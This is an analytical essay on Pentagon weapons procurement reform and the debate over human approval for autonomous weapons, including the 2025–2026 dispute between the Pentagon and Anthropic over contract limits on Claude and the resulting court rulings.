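Sankar's point about capacity is better. The big Chinese arms makers earn on average 27 percent of their revenue from defense, compared with 73 percent for the big American ones. A company with large civilian factories can probably switch some of them to weapons in a crisis. This difference is a good reason to worry about a long war with China, but it isn't evidence about contracting.

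The argument for faster procurement does not depend on China's process being faster. If drone technology changes every year, a 12-year process is too slow even if China's takes 15 years.

### Shield AI's jet and the F-35

Gary Steele put the time "from conception to first flight" for Shield AI's unmanned fighter at less than two years. Osmonbekov compared this with the F-35, which took 23 years from contract award to approval for full-rate production. The two periods end at very different milestones, since a first flight shows that an aircraft can take off and land, while approval for full-rate production comes only after operational testing.

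| Milestone | F-35, from the 2001 contract | Shield AI's jet, from conception |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | About 5 years (2006) | Under 2 years, the company expects |
| First squadron ready for combat | About 14 years (2015) | Not yet known |
| Full-rate production | 23 years | Not yet known |

(Osmonbekov also gives 2011 for the F-35's flight, but that was the first production aircraft. A test aircraft had flown in December 2006.)

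Measured by time to first flight, Shield AI expects to be two or three times as fast, not twelve times. Even this comparison slightly favors the company, because its own figure is a forecast. The F-35 was also a much harder project, with a pilot to keep alive and three versions for three services. Steele acknowledged part of this, saying that Shield AI can move faster because its tests do not put a pilot at risk. That is a sensible reason to expect unmanned aircraft to develop quickly, but it has nothing to do with how the Pentagon writes contracts.

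The Air Force's program for unmanned fighters that fly alongside piloted ones offers a fairer comparison. In April 2024 it picked Anduril and General Atomics to build competing designs. General Atomics, which has made drones for the military since the 1990s, flew its aircraft in August 2025, 16 months later. Anduril's Fury flew at the end of October. The Air Force therefore got two new jets into the air in about a year and a half under the old system that startups criticize. These flights don't show whether it can get hundreds of the jets to squadrons as quickly, which is the stage where startups say the system fails.

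### What the fast programs have delivered

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program close to what the startups wanted. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months, to keep pace with China. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) noted that autumn that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. Hicks later secured about $1 billion over two years.

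Replicator's 24-month deadline passed in August 2025. By then the military had received hundreds of systems rather than the thousands planned, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and that others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in the numbers the Pentagon wanted. Still, hundreds of weapons in two years is quick by Pentagon standards, and the same result would have looked like a success if the goal had been more modest.

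Replicator is also useful evidence about what causes delay. The deputy secretary of defense personally pushed it, it had money, and it bypassed much of the usual process. If paperwork had been the main obstacle, removing so much of it should have produced closer to thousands of systems. The remaining obstacles were getting the systems to work and making them in large numbers.

Several companies had bad test results in 2025. That August, Reuters reported on accidents in Navy trials of drone boats. Off California, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another boat ran into its side, went over its deck and dropped back into the water. Two young companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the boats. In an earlier test, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris,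 a large established contractor that supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood by the product's safety and capability.

In November, the Wall Street Journal described a series of failures at Anduril. During a Navy test in May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's Lattice software had stopped obeying commands and sat idle in the water. A ground test had damaged the engine of a Fury, and a trial of an anti-drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that it improves its products by testing constantly and failing often, and that such setbacks are normal in weapons development.

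Anduril's defense of its failures is reasonable. SpaceX blew up many rockets while developing the most reliable one in the world, and a company with no failed tests is probably not testing rigorously. But the defense only works if the military finds the failures before it depends on the weapon, so it is also an argument for rigorous testing.

A dispute over an Army data network is more worrying than the boats. The Army had hired Anduril, with Palantir and other partners, to build a prototype of a new command system for sharing data and orders across a division. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote in a memo that the prototype was "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw which information or check that the software was secure. After the memo became public in October, Anduril said the memo described an outdated version. Palantir said nobody had found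 vulnerabilities in its platform, and Army officials said they had dealt with the problems or were doing so.

The companies may well be right that the faults were temporary, but a security fault is harder to notice than one boat ramming another. A network could show battle plans to the wrong people and still perform well in every exercise, and the Army might not learn of the problem until an enemy exploited it. Security reviews are meant to catch such faults, and Sankar had asked Congress a year earlier to simplify them. He may be right that they are needlessly repetitive, since companies often go through a new approval for each contract. One thorough review would be better than five shallow ones, but the review in this case did find real problems.

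The Army had already bought in quantity too early with its augmented-reality goggles, which overlay information on what a soldier sees. After eight years and three separate acquisition efforts, it had nearly 10,000 headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). The Army had used an accelerated purchasing route, and the manufacturer was Microsoft, the kind of commercial technology company that reformers want to bring in. Anduril took over the project in 2025.

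Britain offers a more encouraging example. The British Army's Project Asgard connects sensors, targeting software and strike drones, and aims to cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to minutes. The army signed contracts early in 2025 with suppliers including the German startup Helsing, and used a first version in a NATO exercise in Estonia that May. Getting new equipment from contract to troops in about four months is impressive for any European army. However, there was only enough equipment for an exercise, not a whole army, and it was not tested in combat. Britain's plan to build a much larger targeting network by 2027 is a harder test.

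The British Army's Ajax armored vehicle is also one of the best arguments against slow procurement, because it shows that a slow purchase is not necessarily a careful one. The Army began paying for the vehicle's development in 2010 and declared the first unit ready in November 2025. Within weeks it had to stop using the vehicle because noise and vibration had made about 30 soldiers ill.

### Is contracting the bottleneck?

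The benefit of faster contracting depends on how much of the total time contracting takes. Suppose a big program spends two years on paperwork (requirements, budgets and contracts), seven on development, one on operational testing and two on building the first batch. Halving the paperwork time shortens the 12-year wait by one year. If a company already has a finished drone that it can deliver in three months, but the paperwork still takes two years, halving the paperwork time cuts the wait from 27 months to 15. These numbers are invented, but they show why a drone startup and a submarine builder can disagree about the main cause of delay and both be right.

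The Pentagon's experience with faster procurement provides some evidence. Since 2018, it has put some programs on the middle tier of acquisition, which skips much of the usual process and is meant to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered this route with immature technology, and many of them struggled. Of the eight programs with such technology still on the route, seven had not yet made it ready. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program took seven years just to identify which new technologies the vehicle depended on. By contrast, the F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, started with technology that already worked and reached full-rate production within five years.

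This result partly supports the startups. GAO advises the military to begin a fast program only with mature technology and to develop anything immature separately. Anduril, which pays for its own development, would say it already works this way. The 2023 letter made much the same point when it said that development was no longer the obstacle. If the startups' products are finished, the government should be able to buy them quickly. But Replicator and the drone-boat trials suggest that "finished" can mean anything from a drone that soldiers have used in combat to a prototype that works in calm weather.

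Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examined eight kinds of bottleneck that slow the military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the test case. Besides contracting, they include a weakened industrial base and a military culture that decades of superiority have made resistant to change. Building autonomous drones in very large numbers would require developing replacements for Chinese parts and adding a great deal of factory capacity. The military would then need new tactics, units, training and supply arrangements to use them. Even a perfect procurement law would not automatically bring about any of these changes.

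Steckler also thinks that a major war would remove most of these barriers, as big wars have done before, but that it might then be too late. This gives advocates a good answer to anyone who says the Pentagon can speed up when it has to. The Pentagon can sign contracts faster in an emergency, but it can't produce a factory for electric motors on short notice.

The shortage of staff gets less attention than any other. Most of the programs that GAO surveyed reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing staff who left. A program office that has lost its experienced contracting officers will probably buy more slowly, no matter how many procurement rules are cut.

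Sankar's 2024 statement to the House committee suggests that the rules were only part of the problem. Sankar said purchasing officials already had fast options, including urgent requests from troops in the field and flexible agreements that avoid most contracting rules, but seldom used them. Palantir, Sankar said, would probably have gone out of business without the urgent requests that came from Iraq and Afghanistan. Officials avoid these routes because the system discourages risk-taking. They are more likely to have to answer to Congress for buying a bad weapon quickly than for buying a good one slowly. Schimpf also told Congress that it had "never been easier" for a new company to get research or prototype money, and asked for larger production contracts instead. Both executives described a government that has the legal power to buy from them but doesn't use it enough. More money for production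 and better incentives for officials would address that more directly than cutting reviews.

### The 2025 reforms and the test office

The Trump administration has adopted much of the startups' program. In an April 2025 executive order, Trump told the Pentagon to revise or drop unnecessary purchasing rules. In November, Hegseth issued memos that renamed the Defense Acquisition System the "Warfighting Acquisition System" and replaced single-program management with portfolios. A portfolio manager would oversee a group of related weapons and could, in principle, move effort from one that was failing to one that was working. The accompanying strategy also proposed a new route for delivering complete kill chains, meaning everything needed to find a target, strike it and check the result. The Pentagon would aim to deliver each one within 24 months of a request, using products already on the market.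 In the defense act for 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to favor commercial products and competition.

Most of this makes sense, and GAO had recommended some of it for years. It is too early to say whether it works, because a change made in late 2025 could hardly have affected the average for programs that started in the 2010s. There are already signs of trouble, though. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on December 3, 2026, compared the services' reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans did not fully provide for developing weapons in repeated small steps, or for letting portfolio managers make trade-offs. This was partly because the services hesitated to give those managers full authority and found it hard to bring together requirements, budgets and purchasing, which separate offices had handled for decades.

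The cuts to the operational test office are harder to defend. Hegseth's May 2025 order left it with 46 people and ended its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and there may have been some. But if the aim was faster weapons, he needed evidence that the office had been slowing them down. GAO examined that question in 2015 and found that the office's oversight had led to few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and schedule.

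Testing does take time, and a test plan designed for a bomber is excessive for a quadcopter. The November strategy's idea of fitting each test plan to a program's size and type is good. Sankar's method of fielding early also suits some software well. If a planning tool draws a supply route wrong, an officer notices, the company fixes it that week, and nobody is hurt. Early fielding suits weapons much less well, because the first sign of a fault may be an interceptor killing the crew of a friendly helicopter it misidentified as a drone.

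Steckler recommends that the Pentagon modernize testing and oversight but not eliminate them, because soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust. This argument should appeal to the companies too. If an independent office has tried hard to make a drone fail and couldn't, its maker can show the next commander better evidence than a sales brochure. Cutting the testers might therefore speed up the delivery of weapons but delay their use.

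### A command that buys its own weapons

The Autonomous Warfare Command would take the procurement argument furthest. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Usually, the Army, Navy and other services buy weapons, and the combatant commands fight with them. The new command would do some of both for drones and robots, much as Special Operations Command already does for its specialized equipment. Hegseth said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", with operators and entrepreneurs working together and more of the money close to frontline units.

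A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. The team is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger army of French knights, though Vincent pointed out that France went on to win the war. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027. Hegseth also announced a separate study of future warfare, Project Meridian, and named Anduril's Palmer Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich as its co-directors.

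The idea behind the command resembles two of Sankar's theses: that the people who fight should have money to spend, and that writing requirements and delivering weapons should not be separate jobs. It has advantages. A unit that finds on Monday that the enemy is jamming its drones could talk to the engineers on Tuesday, without first persuading a requirements office in Washington that the problem exists. It could also stop paying for a drone that its troops had given up on.

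The danger is that the same organization would choose a weapon, pay for it and then judge whether it had chosen well. Sankar's model is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor program for some three decades, wrote many of its safety standards and enforced them. That worked, but Rickover was strict about safety and stayed long enough to live with the consequences of his decisions. A four-star commander who has promised quick results and will move on in three years is under different pressures. An independent test office could check such a command, which is another reason to regret that the office is shrinking.

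The command also needs money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was counting on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but that by late October its passage was in doubt.

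## The argument for fewer limits on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's leaders support faster procurement, and Congress's auditors mostly do too. Letting weapons fire without a person's approval is much more controversial, and advocates rely more heavily on the speed of combat to justify it. They point to attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. They predict that such attacks will become typical of war, and that an enemy such as China will not slow its own weapons to keep a person involved. They conclude that governments should drop rules requiring human approval, and that AI companies should drop contract terms requiring it.

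Some attacks are certainly that fast, and the Navy has had automatic guns to defend ships against them since 1980. The prediction that they will become typical is also plausible, at least for defense. In a January 2025 conversation with George, Schimpf said that drones now threaten every unit and every soldier, so counter-drone equipment has to spread from specialists in an operations center to every vehicle in the field. If that happens, thousands of ordinary crews will face decisions that only air-defense crews face now. That change would not speed up other decisions, such as whether to bomb a warehouse.

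Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in the New York Times in July 2023 that America's adversaries would not stop to debate the merits of military AI. He is probably right about China, but the point is easy to overrate. A missile takes just as long to arrive whether a Chinese colonel or a Chinese computer chose its target, so the defenders have the same number of seconds either way. An enemy that drops human approval makes its own decisions faster. It might, for example, fire at a ship as soon as it finds one, before the ship has moved. American forces would need to match that speed only in fights where the few minutes saved matter.

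### What executives say about human approval

Executives disagree about human approval, sometimes within one company. Luckey told Fox News Sunday that life-and-death decisions are so morally fraught that you should use "the best technology available to you, regardless of what it is". Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, took this as an endorsement of machines making the decision. That goes slightly further than Luckey's words, since the best technology might be software that advises a person. But Luckey didn't rule out letting machines decide.

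Schimpf, who runs the company Luckey founded, sounded stricter. He told George that "nobody is talking about having full-blown AI deciding who lives and dies", and that the commander who uses a weapon is accountable for what it does. He described an attack on an airfield in which drones found threats by themselves and then prompted a person to decide whether to engage. But he said "there's no choice" about automating defense against drones, because people with minutes to live panic and decide badly. Even there, he described software that suggests a response and then carries it out, which leaves room for a person to approve the response first.

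Schimpf's two positions are compatible, because a commander who switches on an anti-drone laser can be accountable for everything it hits without approving any of the shots. This works as long as the commander can roughly predict what the laser will do. It works much less well for a weapon that roams a city for six hours and attacks a van, since the commander could truthfully say that nobody expected it to choose that target.

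Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded Shield AI, said in September 2024 that no one, including Congress, wanted weapons whose software makes the final decision to kill. A few weeks later Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who now invests in defense companies, objected to treating autonomy as a yes-or-no question. He imagined a war in which China's weapons fire on their own while an American has to press a button for every shot, and warned that the United States could lose if officials who didn't understand such a fight imposed a crude rule.

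When Helsing announced its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it promised that a human would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. This is a fairly weak promise, because a human "on" the loop can supervise and intervene but doesn't have to approve each decision. In a 2023 essay, Karp argued for building AI weapons despite the risks, but he also called for guardrails on how freely AI programs could connect themselves to power grids and defense networks. Those guardrails would limit autonomy, but they don't settle who approves a strike.

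Most advocates of fewer limits accept a human role but oppose a fixed rule about what that role must be. Their position is hard to test because almost any weapon has some human role, even if it is only switching the weapon on.

### The missile, the drone swarm and Anthropic's exceptions

The most detailed public argument about speed and human approval came from a government official in a dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that had never built a weapon. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose AI models, since 2024. In July 2025, the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

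Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took over its AI work that August and read the contracts. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on planning strikes with missiles or bombs. A military can hardly accept that from a planning tool, and Anthropic gave way on most of it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company agreed to drop most restrictions but insisted on two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. (The surveillance dispute was just as bitter, but it has nothing to do with the speed of combat.)

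Michael tested the ban on autonomous warfare with two scenarios. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. At five times the speed of sound, a missile travels about 150 kilometers in that time. Michael was thinking of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would shoot at missiles partly from space. He suggested that AI might tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. In the other scenario, hundreds of drones attack a base at night while the soldiers are asleep, and only an automatic laser can shoot them down in time.

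The two sides agree that Anthropic offered exceptions for cases like these. On the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, Michael said Anthropic's people granted an exception for the missile, then another for the swarm, until he told them that "exceptions doesn't work" (quoted at length in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

Michael and Anthropic disagree about whether the missile exception required a phone call. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's people had answered "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception", and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. He later swore in a court declaration that they had said this at a meeting on December 4, 2025. An Anthropic spokesman called his account "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense "and similar uses" (Albergotti,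 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

A third version involves an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, which reprints a Washington Post report, cites a defense official who said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to this scenario by saying the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so a call would be possible but a bad plan, while the 90-second case would leave no time for one. Anthropic denied this version too.

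If Anthropic did ask for a phone call, Michael was right to be appalled. But the alleged request matters less than its publicity suggests, because the two sides kept exchanging draft contract language for three months after the December meeting. Albergotti reports that Amodei told Hegseth directly on February 24 that Claude could be used to automate missile defense. So by the time the Pentagon punished Anthropic, the company had already accepted the use Michael cited to show that its limits were unworkable.

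Anthropic also had no technical means of vetoing a shot in mid-attack. The district court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. An officer with 90 seconds before an attack hit could have used Claude anyway, and any legal dispute would have come afterward.

A contract term can still do harm, but it does so years earlier, during design. Engineers will not build a missile shield around a model whose license might forbid the job, so in practice an unclear ban means nobody integrates the model at all. This is a better argument for Michael's side than the phone call, and it depends more on clear drafting than on response speed. The argument also concerned future weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*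 (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

### "All lawful uses"

Michael wanted to replace the exceptions with a single permission for "any lawful use." On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put that language in every contract for AI services. On February 24 he told Amodei that Anthropic's worries were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military. He gave the company until the afternoon of February 27 to accept.

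Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused to provide Claude without restrictions, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential.

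Amodei refused on February 26. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI quickly reached its own deal, and Michael said that Google and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI says its contract has the same safeguards that Anthropic wanted, but Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

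Oddly, the Pentagon also said it did not want what Anthropic refused to allow. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that it did not want AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But Michael openly wanted more autonomy in drones and underwater vehicles. The two positions are compatible only if "human involvement" includes a commander's decision to launch the weapon, which is roughly how Directive 3000.09 treats human judgment.

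By this point Michael's argument no longer depended on speed. In February he told reporters that Congress, the president and the agencies should set the rules, and that letting one company add its own was "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*. This argument is about who has the authority to set limits, so it would apply equally to a weapon that chose its targets slowly.

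The argument is serious, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars its missiles may be used in. But "lawful" is a loose standard here, because Congress had not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many existing limits on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a vendor that accepts "all lawful uses" agrees in advance to whatever that policy becomes. Albergotti cites Lawfare writers who thought the real problem was that a defense secretary and a startup's chief executive were negotiating rules that Congress ought to write.

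### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws and has lost in court on one and won on the other. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, the California district court set aside the designation under that law. The judge ruled that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and that they had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product. She noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

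The second law, passed in 2018, refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives irrelevant. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that it still shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

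Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports that the company asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request still appeared to be pending on November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its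 classified AI work off Claude by October.

The judges ruled on what the government may do to a supplier, not on whether an AI system should fire without approval. But as long as the September ruling stands, an AI company that wants military business has a strong reason not to ask for limits on autonomous weapons.

### How defense companies and investors took sides

Luckey backed the Pentagon. In March 2026 he told the New York Post that anyone who wants a defense company to be more selective about its customers than the law requires wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, 2026). He also made a more practical objection: if every supplier has its own limits, the Pentagon will have to check each operation against "five different companies' versions" of them (Axios, *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*,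 2026).

He also said that somebody could probably have won equivalent policies "by talking about it in exactly the right way", and that personalities had played a part. This is a surprising concession, because if a more tactful company could have had the same limits, then the limits were tolerable even in the cases of the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm.

Karp's anger had more to do with his own company. Speaking at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit in March, he predicted that the government would nationalize AI companies if they both took away white-collar jobs and refused to serve the military. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) explains that Palantir's AI platform depends on other companies' models. Claude was one of the best it had, so a ban on Claude would force Palantir to rebuild products in the middle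 of contracts. Palantir had also helped start the dispute. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played, and a Palantir executive who took this as disapproval told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

Other parts of the industry supported Anthropic, or at least opposed the punishment. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in the appeals court. In the California case, associations of government contractors said that contracts had been terminated and that members had no clear guidance on work Claude had already helped produce. Foundation for American Innovation (2026) published a letter from national security, business and technology figures who called the designation a "category error". An anonymous defense-technology investor told the Washington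 Post that the administration "just wants everyone to bend the knee".

Most of this opposition concerned the government's treatment of a supplier. A contractor can think Anthropic was wrong about autonomous weapons and still fear a government that blacklists companies over contract terms. On the other side, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a pro-Trump think tank, argued that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another vendor. As Dean Ball, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said, the solution was to cancel the contract. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

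### Does missile defense justify a general permission?

Both of Michael's scenarios involve shooting down unmanned machines that are already attacking, which makes automatic fire unusually easy to justify. The attacker has set the pace, so the defender can't choose to take longer. The target is identifiable because it is flying at the base. There are usually few bystanders in its path, and holding fire will probably get people killed. Michael made part of this case when he called an automatic response in space low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

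The case for speed in defending against hypersonic missiles hardly applies to a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters. The side that sends the drone chooses when to send it, and a man carrying a long object across a street may be a fighter or a civilian. If the drone waits ten minutes for a person to look at the video, the worst result is often that the man gets away. A planned first strike allows even more time, because the attacker can spend days on the target list. The danger of escalation when machines fire quickly at each other is a separate objection.

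Directive 3000.09 already treats defense separately by exempting supervised defenses against unmanned targets. Michael knew this when he told reporters in February that the Pentagon had long had plenty of rules on autonomy, giving the example of a drone swarm attacking a base when "the human reaction time is not fast enough". He was arguing that Anthropic's extra limits were unnecessary, and the example supports that. But it isn't a reason to loosen the existing rules if they already cover such an attack. Even the case of the sleeping soldiers fits the exemption, provided that somebody on watch can switch the laser off.

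Defense and attack can be hard to tell apart. A radar might detect a truck raising a missile launcher that will fire at the base in two minutes. Destroying the truck is defensive in purpose, but the truck has a crew, and it may be parked beside a house. A small boat speeding toward a warship at night might be a robot full of explosives, or it might carry a frightened fisherman. The speed argument has some force in cases like these, and the exemption for unmanned targets doesn't help. Advocates should press these cases, but Michael's examples were much easier.

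Jamming provides a better argument for autonomous attack. If the enemy cuts the radio link, nobody can approve a strike, and a drone that needs approval becomes useless. Schimpf mentioned jamming as one of the limits on piloted drones. One partial solution is for a person to choose the target while the link still works and let the drone finish the attack alone, which the directive counts as semi-autonomous. That doesn't work when the drone has to fly for an hour behind enemy lines before it finds a target. A government might reasonably permit more autonomy for such missions, for instance against warships in open water, because communications are lost and there are few bystanders. That decision would not depend on how many seconds a missile-defense crew has to react.

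Michael seems to accept much of this in practice. He told the *All-In* hosts that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk, which is sensible and very different from a general permission. But he wanted vendors to give the Pentagon a general permission so that it could set the limits itself.

### Cases nobody can list in advance

Michael replied to the offer of exceptions that he couldn't know "every exception for a three-million-person department" or predict what the military might need over the next 20 years. This is a good objection to a list of exceptions, because nobody writing a contract in 2015 would have thought to include drones that trail fiber-optic cable, and soldiers shouldn't die because of an omission like that.

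This objection is weaker against a rule that defines a category instead of listing weapons. A contract could allow automatic fire, under human supervision, at any attacking unmanned weapon and forbid it at people. That would cover the missile, the swarm, and attacking unmanned weapons not yet invented. The directive already describes kinds of attack and target without listing weapons. Anthropic's phrase "missile defense and similar uses" was apparently a step toward such a category, though "similar" would have needed a definition.

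Some cases would still fall between the categories, and their outcome would depend on the default. Under Anthropic's approach, autonomous use was forbidden unless the company had agreed to it, while under Michael's it was allowed unless the law forbade it. As a compromise, a contract could let the Pentagon invoke an emergency exception on its own authority, much like the directive's waiver, and tell the company afterward. This would remove the need for the phone call, but Anthropic would have to trust the Pentagon not to declare emergencies routinely.

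The 20-year horizon is also a little misleading, because the July 2025 agreement ran for two years. If a new kind of attack appeared, the parties could change the terms at renewal or sooner. Michael could fairly answer that the military builds systems around a model and can't easily remove it. Moving off Claude took months, which supports his point.

Luckey's worry about a patchwork of company rules is harder to dismiss, but it supports uniform limits rather than fewer limits. An operation might use one company's model to read radar data, another's to match interceptors to targets and a third's to plan the counterattack. If each company defines "autonomous weapon" differently, a staff officer could need a lawyer to find out whether the combination is allowed. A single strict rule would solve this problem as well as having no rule would. Congress could write one that applies to every supplier,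 as some senators are trying to do.

### Errors by machines and by people

Anthropic refused mainly because of concerns about reliability, which had little to do with speed or democracy. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that the best AI systems of early 2026 were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. This objection applies even if every premise about fast combat is true, because a faster weapon that can't tell a bus from a troop carrier hits more buses before anyone notices.

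Software with a lower error rate than a human analyst can still make more mistakes if it checks more targets. Suppose an analyst checks ten possible targets an hour and gets 5 percent wrong, or one mistake every two hours. Software that checks a thousand an hour and gets 1 percent wrong makes ten mistakes an hour, twenty times as many as the analyst. If the military attacks whatever the software picks, it will kill more people by mistake.

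The rarity of real targets also makes identifications less reliable when a weapon searches for them. A drone might look at 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. If it recognizes 99 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers, it will pick out about ten launchers and 100 innocent vehicles. A person who reviewed those 110 images could reject many of the mistakes. If the same software defended a base against forty attacking drones with two friendly aircraft nearby, it would misidentify an average of one friendly aircraft in every fifty such raids. The software could be acceptable for defending the base and disastrous for finding launchers, which is another reason not to infer a general permission for autonomous weapons from missile defense.

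Advocates reply, rightly, that people make terrible mistakes too, especially when tired or afraid. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was diving at them, but the ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing. A system that read the altitude correctly, unaffected by the crew's fear, might have saved everyone on the plane.

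In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and then an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question that classification. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. A human in the loop doesn't help much if that person has only a few seconds and no independent information. The Patriot failed in these cases even though it was doing the job that suits automation best, defending against missiles in open sky.

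Ramos (2026) gives a soldier's account of the problem in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, the Army Ranger platoon Ramos led was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorized them to shoot. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

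Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He wants such software to inform the decision, not make it, though an advocate of autonomy could use the same story to argue for replacing the platoon leader. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that AI structurally cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or burying a bomb.

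"Cannot" is probably too strong. AI systems have improved so quickly that it would be rash to rule out any kind of recognition, and Amodei's objection was about the models available at the time. Ramos can fairly say that nobody has publicly shown a machine doing this job well among civilians, against an enemy trying to fool it. Trials could test this by putting a machine and a tired, frightened crew through the same realistic scenarios and counting the mistakes of each. They should also include a crew assisted by software, since Ramos recommends that arrangement and Schimpf says Anduril is building it. If the machine alone makes the fewest mistakes in a particular job, requiring a person to approve each shot in that job would lead to avoidable deaths, even when there was plenty of time to ask.

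## How the same premise once supported a warning about flash war

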